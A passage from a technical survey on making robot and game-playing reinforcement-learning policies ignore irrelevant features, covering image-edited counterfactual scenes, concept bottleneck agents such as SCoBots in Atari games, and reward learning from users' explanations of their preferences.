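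Some methods try to find the important regions without asking anyone. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses EXPAND alongside methods that measure how strongly each region affects the agent's decisions and protect the most influential ones from alteration. These methods treat whatever the agent relies on as relevant to the task. If a robot has learned to follow the colour of the background, such a method would protect the background and preserve the shortcut. The image-editing system that Hancock and colleagues built would remove such a background, but it doesn't change the policy, which remains just as sensitive to anything the editing misses.

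### Altered scenes from image and video models

Irrelevant changes to a scene still disrupt current robot policies. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports that the robot policy π0.5 succeeded in 18 of 20 trials when picking up a cucumber or handing over a flower, but in only 7 of 20 after the researchers put a carrot next to the cucumber and more flowers next to the flower.

Peng and colleagues could alter their scenes easily because they worked in simulators. Image models can now make similar changes to photographs of real scenes. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave an image editor instructions such as adding a person near the table or turning the lighting red. The editor produced four versions of each photograph, and another model chose the most accurate one or discarded them all. The researchers then measured how far each edited image was from the training images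 in the policy's internal representation, and used the share of unusually distant images to predict how often the policy would fail.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for 12 kinds of change in more than 500 trials on a real robot. Predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. Some effects were hard to guess. Changing the table's height cut success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. They then collected about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to reduce success the most, which made the policy two to seven times as successful under those conditions.

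The user would probably call a different table height irrelevant, since she wants the object whatever the height, but the arm has to move differently to reach it. Copies of a demonstration that change the table height but keep the old actions would teach the wrong movement, so the robot needs new demonstrations.

The edited images had flaws too. Edits to the lighting left the old shadows in place, and the overhead and wrist cameras showed inconsistent versions of an added object. Image edits also cannot reveal the effect of an invisible change, such as a heavier mug.

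An edited photograph also provides only the first frame of a counterfactual demonstration. Showing the user a whole run requires a system that predicts what the cameras will see after each action. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team built such a system in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). An image model edits the overhead camera's view, and a version of the video model Veo fills in the robot's other three views. Another version of Veo then generates the next images from the movements the policy chooses, and the policy responds to those images.

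The team compared the generated runs with more than 1,600 real trials. For its best policy, the system correctly predicted that distracting toys would reduce success the least, a different background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, although the predictions were too low. The videos could also show why a policy failed. In one, the arm was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but went to a more familiar banana. A user could understand this failure at once, but the researchers didn't test the videos on users.

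Individual videos may be much less reliable than these averages suggest. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models on pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a robot's success rate differed sharply. The best model for each kind of change identified the scene with the lower success rate only 68.5% of the time for changes in position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. Repeating the runs in the original simulator gave the right answer 95% to 100% of the time. The models also understated the difference in success rate in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut success from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement.

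Zhang and colleagues did not include Veo among their seven models or test colour or material. But their scenes are close to the point where success turns into failure. Peng's search also works near that point, because it looks for the smallest change that makes a failed run succeed. A video model that gets such a case wrong could show the owner a success that would never happen, and she would then answer a question about the wrong concept.

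Editing can fail or take too long. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), which alters images to train models that answer questions about them, reports that 86.6% of 5,079 attempted edits succeeded. The attempts took about 17 hours, or 12 seconds each. At that rate, the 432 single edits for a VIMA scene would take almost an hour and a half, and the pairs of edits about 11 days, not counting the time to run the policy on the results. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check for unintended changes. It outlines the object that the edit should affect, then requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside. If an edit was meant to change only a mug's material, this check would catch a change to the table's colour, but not a change to the mug's shape.

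Some policies already generate a video of what they expect to happen, which could show the user the failure without any editing. *GreenWAM* (2026) reviews 20 failures of such a policy in ordinary scenes and 20 in scenes with random changes. In the ordinary scenes, the policy predicted the outcome correctly in 19 failures but still chose the wrong actions. In the changed scenes, 13 failures came from how it perceived the scene. Either its prediction did not match what happened, or it predicted grasping a distracting object and then did so. A user who watched these videos might learn that the robot had mistaken one object for another, but not which property had confused it.

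None of these later systems asks the user which changes should matter. Majumdar and colleagues chose their 12 changes in advance and counted every drop in success as a weakness. *RoboCurate* (2026) uses an image model to produce varied training scenes, much as Peng and colleagues vary copies of a demonstration. But its designers decide in the prompt what varies, including the table and the object the robot handles. An owner who wants her robot to treat glass differently would have to correct it after this training, when the policy would already have learned to ignore the difference.

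## Policies built from named concepts that a person can remove or reward

The methods described so far correct policies whose internal features have no names, so the user has to work out what a policy responds to from the outside. A designer can instead force everything the policy uses to pass through a layer of named concepts, called a concept bottleneck. A person can then read the layer and remove a concept from it.

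Researchers first studied concept bottlenecks in image classification. One network, $g$, turns a photograph of a bird into concept values such as the colour of its wings, and a second network, $f$, predicts the species from those values alone. A policy with a bottleneck has the same two parts:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes an early version for reinforcement learning, which trains both parts together by minimising

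$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C.$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $L_C$ measures how far the predicted concepts are from their correct labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without $L_C$, the units in the layer could represent anything that helped the agent earn reward, rather than the concepts they are named after.

A mug-fetching robot might have a layer with units for the mug's position, material and owner. If someone removed the material unit, the robot would have to act identically on a glass mug and a ceramic one in otherwise identical scenes. This would make its reliance on material zero by construction, whereas training on copies of a demonstration only pushes reliance towards zero. The guarantee holds only if no other unit carries information about material, but a unit trained to predict one concept can also carry information about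 others (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*).

### Objects, relations and a decision tree

Most concept bottlenecks describe objects one at a time, but an agent often needs to know how objects relate to each other, such as whether a ball is above or below a paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for Atari video games that handle both. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, work in stages:

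$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t.$$

An object extractor turns the screen $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$, with each object's class, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. Fixed formulas then compute relations $\Gamma_t$, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed. These formulas need no training, so a value labelled "distance" is always the distance it names. An action selector uses the resulting numbers to choose the action $a_t$.

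A person couldn't read the last step if the action selector were a neural network, so Delfosse and colleagues train a small network by reinforcement learning and then fit a decision tree that imitates it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single number. In one state of the game Skiing, the path through the tree shows that the agent steers right because its horizontal distance from the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

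A person can guide these agents in two ways. One is to prune concepts before training, by removing an object, a property, a relation, or a relation between one particular pair of objects. Colour is useless in Pong, for example, but in MsPacman it separates the dangerous ghosts from the vulnerable ones. The other is to reward concepts by adding a term to the game's own score:

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g_t \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_{g_t}\, g_t.$$

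Each weight $\alpha_{g_t}$ is positive if the person wants more of the concept and negative if she wants less. If the distance between paddle and ball has a weight of −0.1, an agent whose paddle is 20 pixels from the ball loses 2 points at that step.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of an agent trained without guidance and found that the agent based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

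The game's opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore play well by copying the opponent. This may even work better than following the ball, which flickers on the screen, unlike the paddle.

Ordinary deep agents, which learn from the screen image, had the same weakness, but importance maps, the usual explanation method, did not reveal it. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision, and they marked both paddles and the ball, the three things a good player would watch. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play, both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to the level of random play. The maps had correctly shown that the opponent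 mattered, but not that the agents needed to see it to play.

To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents on the remaining objects. These agents could play both the standard game and the version with the invisible opponent. In the standard game, they averaged 17.5 points out of a maximum of 21, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see everything. They had learned to win with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

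Removing the opponent works only if the agent is retrained. Deleting the opponent from the old agent's inputs would have the same effect as hiding it, and the old agent had never learned to use the ball. Training the pruned agent took almost six hours, so an owner could not see the result of such a correction immediately.

A person also has to remove everything the policy could use to reconstruct the concept. If she removes the distance between the paddles but keeps their positions, a neural network can still calculate the distance. Delfosse and colleagues saw this when they removed all the relations. The agents with neural action selectors did noticeably worse in only one of nine games, but those with decision trees did worse in six, because a tree tests one number at a time and cannot easily subtract one position from another.

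Pruning is also limited to removing a concept entirely. The opponent's position is arguably relevant to Pong, since a skilled player would aim away from the opponent, and the fault lay in how the agent used it. Removing the opponent ended the shortcut but also made that kind of aiming impossible. The agent's score did not suffer, though it might against a better opponent.

### Rewarding concepts in Kangaroo and Skiing

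Removing a concept does not help when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but agents learn to stay on the bottom floor because punching monkeys there earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. The guided agents completed the level every time, while the unguided SCoBots and the deep agents did not.

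The reward is described as "progress towards the joey", but its code rewards moving left on some floors, right on others, and upwards throughout, which is the route through the level. A person therefore has to work out most of the solution before writing this reward.

In Skiing, the agent loses points for every moment it spends on the slope and receives a bonus for the gates it passed through only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the agent's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, because it collected a little reward at every step, like the drinking agent in Booth's experiment. Adding a reward for downhill speed solved the problem.

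With both rewards, the guided agents averaged −6,530 points, compared with −23,004 without guidance, −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human. Delfosse and colleagues describe this as reaching human scores, but it is about 83 on their own scale, where random play is 0 and a human is 100.

### Nine games, with guidance from the researchers

The table gives average scores from three training runs. Higher is better in every game.

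| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Deep agent | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
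| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Passing everything through named concepts evidently does little harm to performance in these games. The concept-based agents' lead over the deep agents is less certain. Delfosse and colleagues used a recent version of the games that sometimes repeats the agent's last action, and their deep agents did badly in it. In an older version, deep agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix.

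Guidance can also lower scores. In Boxing, the guided agents scored 69 and the unguided ones 97. The researchers had pruned the objects' previous positions, speeds and velocities here, which would have left the agent unable to tell which way its opponent was moving. That may explain the drop, but they did not test this explanation.

Delfosse and colleagues supplied all the guidance themselves. They knew the games well and could read the code, so their results show what an expert's corrections achieve, but not whether an ordinary player would notice the problem in Pong from a decision tree or write a better first reward for Skiing.

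The object data, which a tool called OCAtari read from the game's memory, was almost perfect. To imitate a real detector, the researchers made the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and added random position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents with neural action selectors learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, these errors were random, and a real detector might fail consistently on one kind of object, such as a kitchen camera system that misses every glass mug. In wider tests on altered Atari games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that object-based inputs helped mainly against visual changes and did not eliminate shortcuts.

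### Correcting a concept while the agent acts

A bottleneck also lets a person change a concept's value during use, which researchers call a concept intervention. If the robot's vision system labels a glass mug as ceramic, the owner can correct that value, and the second part of the policy chooses again. This corrects the agent's perception but doesn't change how much it relies on each concept.

In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) tested interventions by corrupting the concept layer of trained agents. In environments with discrete concepts, they changed each value at random with a probability of 0.2. One of these, DoorKey, is a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It has 12 concepts, so all of them would be right in only about 7% of states. Rewards fell sharply, then recovered as the researchers restored the true values of more concepts, starting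 with those that helped most. In two example states, correcting only whether the door was open changed the agent's action.

The corrections came from the simulator, and each one kept a concept accurate for the whole run. A person would have to repeat the correction at every step, because changing a value does not retrain the vision system. Manual correction is therefore more practical for occasional, important decisions than for a robot arm that acts several times a second.

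Correcting a policy's concepts is more practical if the person knows which concept to correct. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a trained method for choosing which concepts to correct halves a classifier's error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 when the concepts are chosen at random. Concepts also differ widely in how much they affect an agent's performance. *Prism* (2026) studies a policy that plays the board game Go and won every game against the program GnuGo. The researchers tested one concept at a time by replacing the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever that concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate to 51.8%. For 60 of the others, the win rate dropped by less than 5%.

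### The cost of labelling concepts

The vision system needs labelled examples to learn what each concept looks like. Training earlier bottleneck policies required correct labels for every state the agent met. Ye and colleagues put this at between 1 million and 15 million states across their five test environments. At ten seconds per state, a person would need more than 40,000 hours to label 15 million.

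Their method, LICORICE, needs far fewer labels because it chooses the states carefully. It alternates between training the concept part and training the action part, so that the labels come from situations the improving agent actually reaches. It keeps only a random fraction of the states it passes through, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Then it trains several concept networks and asks for labels where they disagree most. For a concept with separate categories, the disagreement among $N$ networks is

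$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\tilde g_i(s) = c\big],$$

where $\tilde g_i(s)$ is the prediction of network $i$. If three of five networks predict that the door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 0.4.

LICORICE reached at least 99% of the best achievable reward with 300 to 500 labelled states in the three simpler environments, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. In a version of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it achieved 100% with 500 labels, while the next best way of using the same number of labels achieved 36%. Ye and colleagues took the labels from the environments' code or the games' memory, though they call them human annotation. A person could not accurately judge some of the Pong concepts from the screen, such as the paddle's acceleration and how fast that acceleration changes.

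An agent can play well even when its concept layer is inaccurate. With 1,000 labels in Pong, the agent earned 99% of the best reward even though 65% of its concept values were wrong. Each of these concepts has at least 88 possible values, and a prediction that is off by one counts as an error, so many of the mistakes may have been small. Even so, a user could not rely on the layer for exact values.

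Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, to supply the labels. With these labels, the agents achieved 83% of the best reward in DoorKey and 88% in a grid with moving obstacles, but less than 25% in the other three environments. In DoorKey, GPT-4o was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, the same concept whose correction changed the agent's action. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

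*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) copes with unreliable labels by using them only as hints. A language model names the objects that matter in a task, such as a microwave's door handle, and a vision model outlines them in the camera image. The policy learns to reproduce these outlines as a side task and earns extra reward for exploring views where it reproduces them badly. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task. But the outlines are not a bottleneck, so a user could not make the policy ignore an object by deleting its outline.

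### Learning what "left of" means in each game

SCoBots use formulas that mean the same thing in every game, which does not suit every concept. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRAIL* that the meaning of "left of" depends on the situation. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same floor as the ladder. In Seaquest, where the agent rescues divers under water, the agent can be left of a diver at any height. In Skiing, the agent's position relative to the flags still ahead is what counts.

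GRAIL's policies use rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same level". For each relation, a small neural network takes the offset between two objects and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). If these networks learned from reward alone, "left" and "right" could swap meanings without affecting the score. Shindo and colleagues therefore had a language model write a short program for each relation, and they penalised the networks for departing from it:

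$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \Big(1 - \gamma\,\frac{t}{T}\Big)\, c\, L_{\text{align}}.$$

The weight $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\gamma$ is 1, the penalty falls to zero by the last training step $T$, so the language model's version has the most influence at the start of training.

In simplified games without enemies, GRAIL worked nearly as well as relations written by experts. With programs from the language model Claude, it scored 3,625 in Kangaroo, compared with 3,683 for the experts' relations. Using the same programs without further learning scored only 910, and learning the relations from reward alone scored 1,280. The penalty made much less difference in Seaquest, where GRAIL scored 981 and learning from reward alone scored 953.

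The relations became more useful as they moved away from the language model's definitions, but their names also became less reliable. In Kangaroo, the learned version of "left of ladder" was sometimes wrongly true for a ladder on another floor, and "on ladder" favoured the top floor, probably because reaching it earns a large reward. A user who removed or rewarded "on ladder" would be editing something other than what she intended.

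In the full games, the agent mixes its rules with a neural policy that sees the whole screen. Removing a relation from the rules does not remove it from the neural policy, so the rules are no longer a true bottleneck. Using named concepts also did not determine which goal the agent pursued. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's programs scored 8,155 points but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, while an agent with expert relations scored 5,925 and reached it 3.48 times. In Seaquest, only the GRAIL agents completed any rescues, though they scored far fewer points than the agent with expert relations.

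Shindo and colleagues used learning only to determine what the relations mean. The list of relations, the rules and the object data all came from elsewhere.

### Choosing concepts automatically

A designer with a long list of candidate concepts still has to decide which ones to put in the layer. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, call a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. To measure this, they use the expected total reward $Q(s,a)$ of an already trained policy, with later rewards counting for less. The distance between two states is the largest difference this makes for any action:

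$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \big|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\big|.$$

The error of a set of concepts $g$ is the largest distance between any two states that it fails to tell apart:

$$\epsilon(g) = \max_{s,s'\,:\,g(s)=g(s')} D_{s,s'}.$$

If $Q$ comes from the best possible policy, a policy whose only inputs are these concepts loses at most $2\epsilon(g)/(1-\gamma)^2$ in total reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

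Raman and colleagues illustrate the choice of concept with four states in a loop. States 1 and 3 give a reward of 1, states 2 and 4 give none, and the agent can stay where it is or move one step either way. It may use one concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3". With "even", the agent stays on odd numbers and moves off even ones, which is optimal, and it receives 9.5 on average. With "divisible by 3", it cannot tell state 1 from states 2 and 4, so it leaves state 1 when it should stay, and it receives 9.1.

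The same example shows how loose the bound can be. Those averages correspond to a discount factor of 0.9. Staying put is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so the second concept has an error of 1.9. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to $2 \times 1.9 / 0.01 = 380$, but the largest actual loss from any state is 0.9, and no policy can earn more than 10. The bound is informative when the error is zero or very small. Otherwise, it mainly justifies preferring smaller errors.

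Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but the researchers' algorithm took less than ten minutes even with 228 candidate concepts. It also tolerates some error in $Q$. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the true value, the error of the chosen set is at most $4\delta$ above the minimum.

Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm in five environments, letting it keep a quarter of the candidate concepts. When the agents received perfect concept values, it beat three simpler selection methods by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid game and 5% in Boxing, but did poorly in Pong. With concepts predicted from images, the algorithm or a variant that allows for prediction errors was best or nearly best in all four environments tested. Its concepts also made interventions more useful. After the researchers corrected a random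 half of the chosen concepts, its agents had the highest reward in all four environments, by margins ranging from 0.5% in Boxing to 87% in the grid game.

Decision-relevance in this sense depends on the reward the agent trained on, whereas task-relevance depends on what the user wants. For a Kangaroo agent that has learned to punch monkeys, the position of the joey hardly affects $Q$, so the algorithm could drop the concept the user cares about most. The algorithm could also keep shortcuts. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together in nearly every state the agent visits, so concepts about either would separate almost the same states, and the algorithm would have little basis for selecting the ball over the paddle. A person would therefore still have to review the selected concepts.

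### When the layer lacks a concept

A missing concept limits a bottleneck policy, just as a missing feature limits a reward, because the policy has to treat states with the same concept values alike. Suppose two such states are equally likely but call for opposite actions, and only the right action earns a reward. A policy that cannot tell them apart gets half the possible reward, however long it trains. In CartPole, Raman and colleagues found that two concepts limited the agent to a score of 38 out of 100. With three concepts, predicted with 95% accuracy, it reached 77.

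A layer without material is ideal for an owner who wants her glass mug treated like any other, but an owner who considers the glass object a cup could never get the robot to leave it alone unless some other concept happened to distinguish it from the mugs. Some information also does not fit the form of the layer. For example, Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of objects cannot describe the maze in MsPacman.

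To add a new relation to SCoBots, a user must first realise that it is missing, then write a function for it and retrain the agent. If the user cannot program, a network trained from feature traces could in principle supply the function.

Another solution is to give the policy a residual, an extra set of unnamed values that carries whatever the concepts leave out. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds one to an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. The residual improves performance when the list of concepts is incomplete. But *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) reports that when the concepts don't help much with the task, the model hardly uses them and relies mainly on the residual.

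This undermines both kinds of correction. If someone pruned the opponent from a Pong agent that had a residual, the paddle's position could simply return through the unnamed values. Interventions suffer too, because correcting a concept usually leaves the residual unchanged, as Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain. They propose to learn how the concepts $c$ and the residual $r$ vary together, as a joint normal distribution. When a person corrects the concepts, the expected residual then changes as well:

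$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(c - \mu_c),$$

where the $\mu$ terms are averages and the $\Sigma$ terms record how strongly the values vary together. If one concept and one residual value each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, raising the concept by 1 raises the expected residual by 0.8. In tests with incomplete sets of concepts, their models predicted better than competing ones and still responded well to corrections.

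The size of the adjustment depends on correlations in the training data, which may no longer hold under distribution shift. In Pong, correcting the ball's position would also change a residual that tracks the opponent's paddle. That change would be right while the opponent follows the ball, but wrong in a version of the game where the opponent stands still.

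## Asking which features explain a preference

A user can edit a policy's named concepts only if a designer built the policy around those concepts. With any other policy, she can say which concepts matter while the robot is still learning its reward, by explaining why she prefers one behaviour to another.

Suppose a robot shows its owner two runs. In run A it brings a red mug, moves fast and stays well away from her laptop. In run B it brings a blue mug, moves slowly and passes close to the laptop. She prefers A. If each difference counts as 1, and the weights on redness, speed and distance can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible rewards. Her choice leaves those for which

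$$w_{\text{colour}} + w_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{distance}} > 0.$$

Ten of the 27 pass. One of them, (−1, 1, 1), describes an owner who dislikes red mugs but accepts one because the run was fast and safe.

If she adds "because of the colour", the weight on redness must be positive, and six rewards remain. If she means that nothing else mattered, only (1, 0, 0) remains. She might use the same words in both cases, so how many rewards the robot rules out depends on what it infers about the features she didn't mention.

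### Learning from what the user leaves unmentioned

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, built a learner that makes this inference. In linguistics, "pragmatic" describes what a listener infers from a speaker's choice of words, including what the speaker didn't say. The learner asks the user which of two examples she prefers, which value of each feature she prefers, and which features decided her choice.

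The method assumes that an example's reward is a weighted sum of separate rewards for its features. It turns the rewards of two feature values into the probability that she prefers one of them, using the same formula as for feature traces, and does the same with total rewards to predict her choice between whole examples. Training minimises

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{examples}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}},$$

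and giving the two parts equal weight worked best.

Her explanation then supplies extra training data. The learner swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two examples, in every combination, and keeps her preference the same. After "because of the colour", it would assume that she also prefers the red mug when that run is the slow one, when it is the one near the laptop, and when it is both. Together with her original answer, these comparisons require that

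$$w_{\text{colour}} > |w_{\text{speed}}| + |w_{\text{distance}}|.$$

If the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, this leaves just (1, 0, 0). If they can take any value, (1, 0.4, −0.3) also passes. But for a given weight on colour, the four comparisons fit best when the other two weights are zero, so training pushes those weights towards zero.

The inference can be wrong even if her explanation is true. Suppose her real weights are 1 for colour and 0.6 each for speed and distance. She mentions colour because it mattered most. But speed and distance together outweigh colour, so if both were swapped she would prefer the blue mug, while the learner would record the opposite preference.

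Peng and colleagues limit the errors that unmentioned features can cause by swapping only values that appear in the pair. A learner could instead give those features any value. If the two runs passed the laptop at 50 and 55 centimetres, the owner would have no reason to mention distance, but this learner would infer that she doesn't mind the robot brushing against the keyboard. The more cautious method seems wise, because people leave out a lot. The business students in Bond's experiments listed fewer than half of the objectives they later recognised as their own.

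Some preferences also cannot be broken down into features to ask about. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

### Choosing mushrooms and flights

Peng and colleagues tested the method on a game in which the user teaches a learner which mushrooms taste best. Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. They used six reward functions, of which two depended on all six features, two on only three, and two on only one. They first simulated a user who answered every question correctly, and measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the best mushroom.

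The full method needed the fewest examples, and plain comparisons needed the most. Leaving out either the feature questions or the swaps made learning slower. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. This makes sense because a user who mentions one feature out of six leaves five to swap, which allows up to 31 extra comparisons, while mentioning all six allows none.

A second task used descriptions of flight preferences that people had written for an earlier study, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 chose which of eight features were relevant to each description. The method still learned faster than one that used only comparisons, despite the untidy wording.

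Finally, 36 people played the mushroom game online, 12 for each of three types of question. Their answers led to the same ranking of methods, again with the biggest gains when few features mattered. However, the researchers had given every participant the reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. Participants could therefore tell from the function which features were relevant, while the mug's owner would have to work out for herself why she preferred run A.

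People who compared the mushrooms feature by feature were more frustrated than people who only compared whole mushrooms ($p = 0.01$), and they took longer ($p = 0.03$). People who also described the important features did not differ significantly from the whole-mushroom group on either measure, even though they answered every question the feature-by-feature group did. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels more natural than judging every feature, but with 12 people in each group, the result could also be due to chance.

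### Reasons in the user's own words

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* requires a list of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user give a reason in an ordinary sentence. In its example, a robot must pick up a box large enough for toys, and every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. The robot can fit all the answers by learning to prefer red, but it will then choose a small red box over a large blue one.

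Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each run $\tau$ into a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$ and uses a language model to turn the task description and the reason into lists $\theta$ and $\psi$ of the same length. The reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. The method splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi(\tau)^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

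Training requires the first part to account for the user's preference. The strict version also penalises any difference in reward between the two runs that comes from the second part. A looser version only encourages the first part to produce a larger difference than the second.

Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in some other tasks. The table shows how often each learned reward was correct in the picking task after the researchers swapped the colours. A score well below 0.5 means the reward depended mostly on colour.

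| Training method | Measured state, two tasks | Measured state, four tasks | Camera images, two tasks | Camera images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0.600 | 0.707 | 0.167 | 0.533 |
| Feature preferences, adapted to sentences | 0.620 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.960 |

The middle row adapts Peng and colleagues' method by training the network to predict the stated reason as well as the preference. This helped with images but not much with measured states, probably because the network could learn about size and still use colour. ReCouPLe discourages this by penalising the rest of the reward. Removing that penalty lowered its average accuracy on swapped colours in the two-task setting from 0.872 to 0.726.

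The reason probably isn't enough by itself, because "the cube is larger" doesn't identify which part of the network's input is size. If the larger cube is always red, the network could store colour in the direction of the reason and satisfy both requirements. Other tasks in which the larger cube is blue and the reason is the same discourage this solution, and every ReCouPLe experiment with the cubes included at least one such task. If an owner's comparisons all show large red boxes, the robot could still learn to prefer red even though the owner gave the right reason.

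Users wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe scored 0.783 on the picking task, compared with 0.820 with reasons for all of them. Doubling the number of comparisons raised ReCouPLe's score to 0.913 but barely helped the other methods. Varying the wording of the reasons didn't hurt performance.

In another set of tasks, the background colour indicated which run was preferred, and a preference could have several reasons. With the backgrounds swapped, the looser version scored 0.793 and 0.900 on two pushing tasks, the strict version 0.713 and 0.760, and plain comparisons 0.233 and 0.113. The strict version treats every difference the user doesn't mention as irrelevant, which is a mistake if she has mentioned only one of several reasons.

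A program supplied all the reasons. They were always true in the cube tasks, but in the tasks with coloured backgrounds the program drew them at random. It favoured features on which the preferred run did much better, but it could also pick one that had made no difference. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect, and suggest asking for them only when they would help most.

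### Telling the user which feature to judge

A robot can also choose its comparisons more carefully. The usual method picks the pair of runs with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward:

$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(w \mid q)\big].$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $q$ is the user's answer. Suppose the ten rewards that remained after the owner chose run A are equally likely. Showing her the same pair again would provide no information. If the robot instead shows her two runs that differ only in the colour of the mug, six of the rewards predict that she will choose red, three that she won't mind and one that she will choose blue, so the expected gain is about 1.3 bits. Earlier work used this calculation only for small reward models, such as weighted sums, but *Subspace Inference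 Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends it to neural networks.

The calculation works badly when the robot is confident in a wrong estimate. Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee may concentrate on the laptop and forget about the person sitting nearby. The robot then misjudges how much the distance to the person matters, and its first questions serve to correct that estimate. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes a robot that first discards the estimate. It keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, treats the weight of a neglected feature as unknown, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The most informative comparisons are then those that vary the neglected feature.

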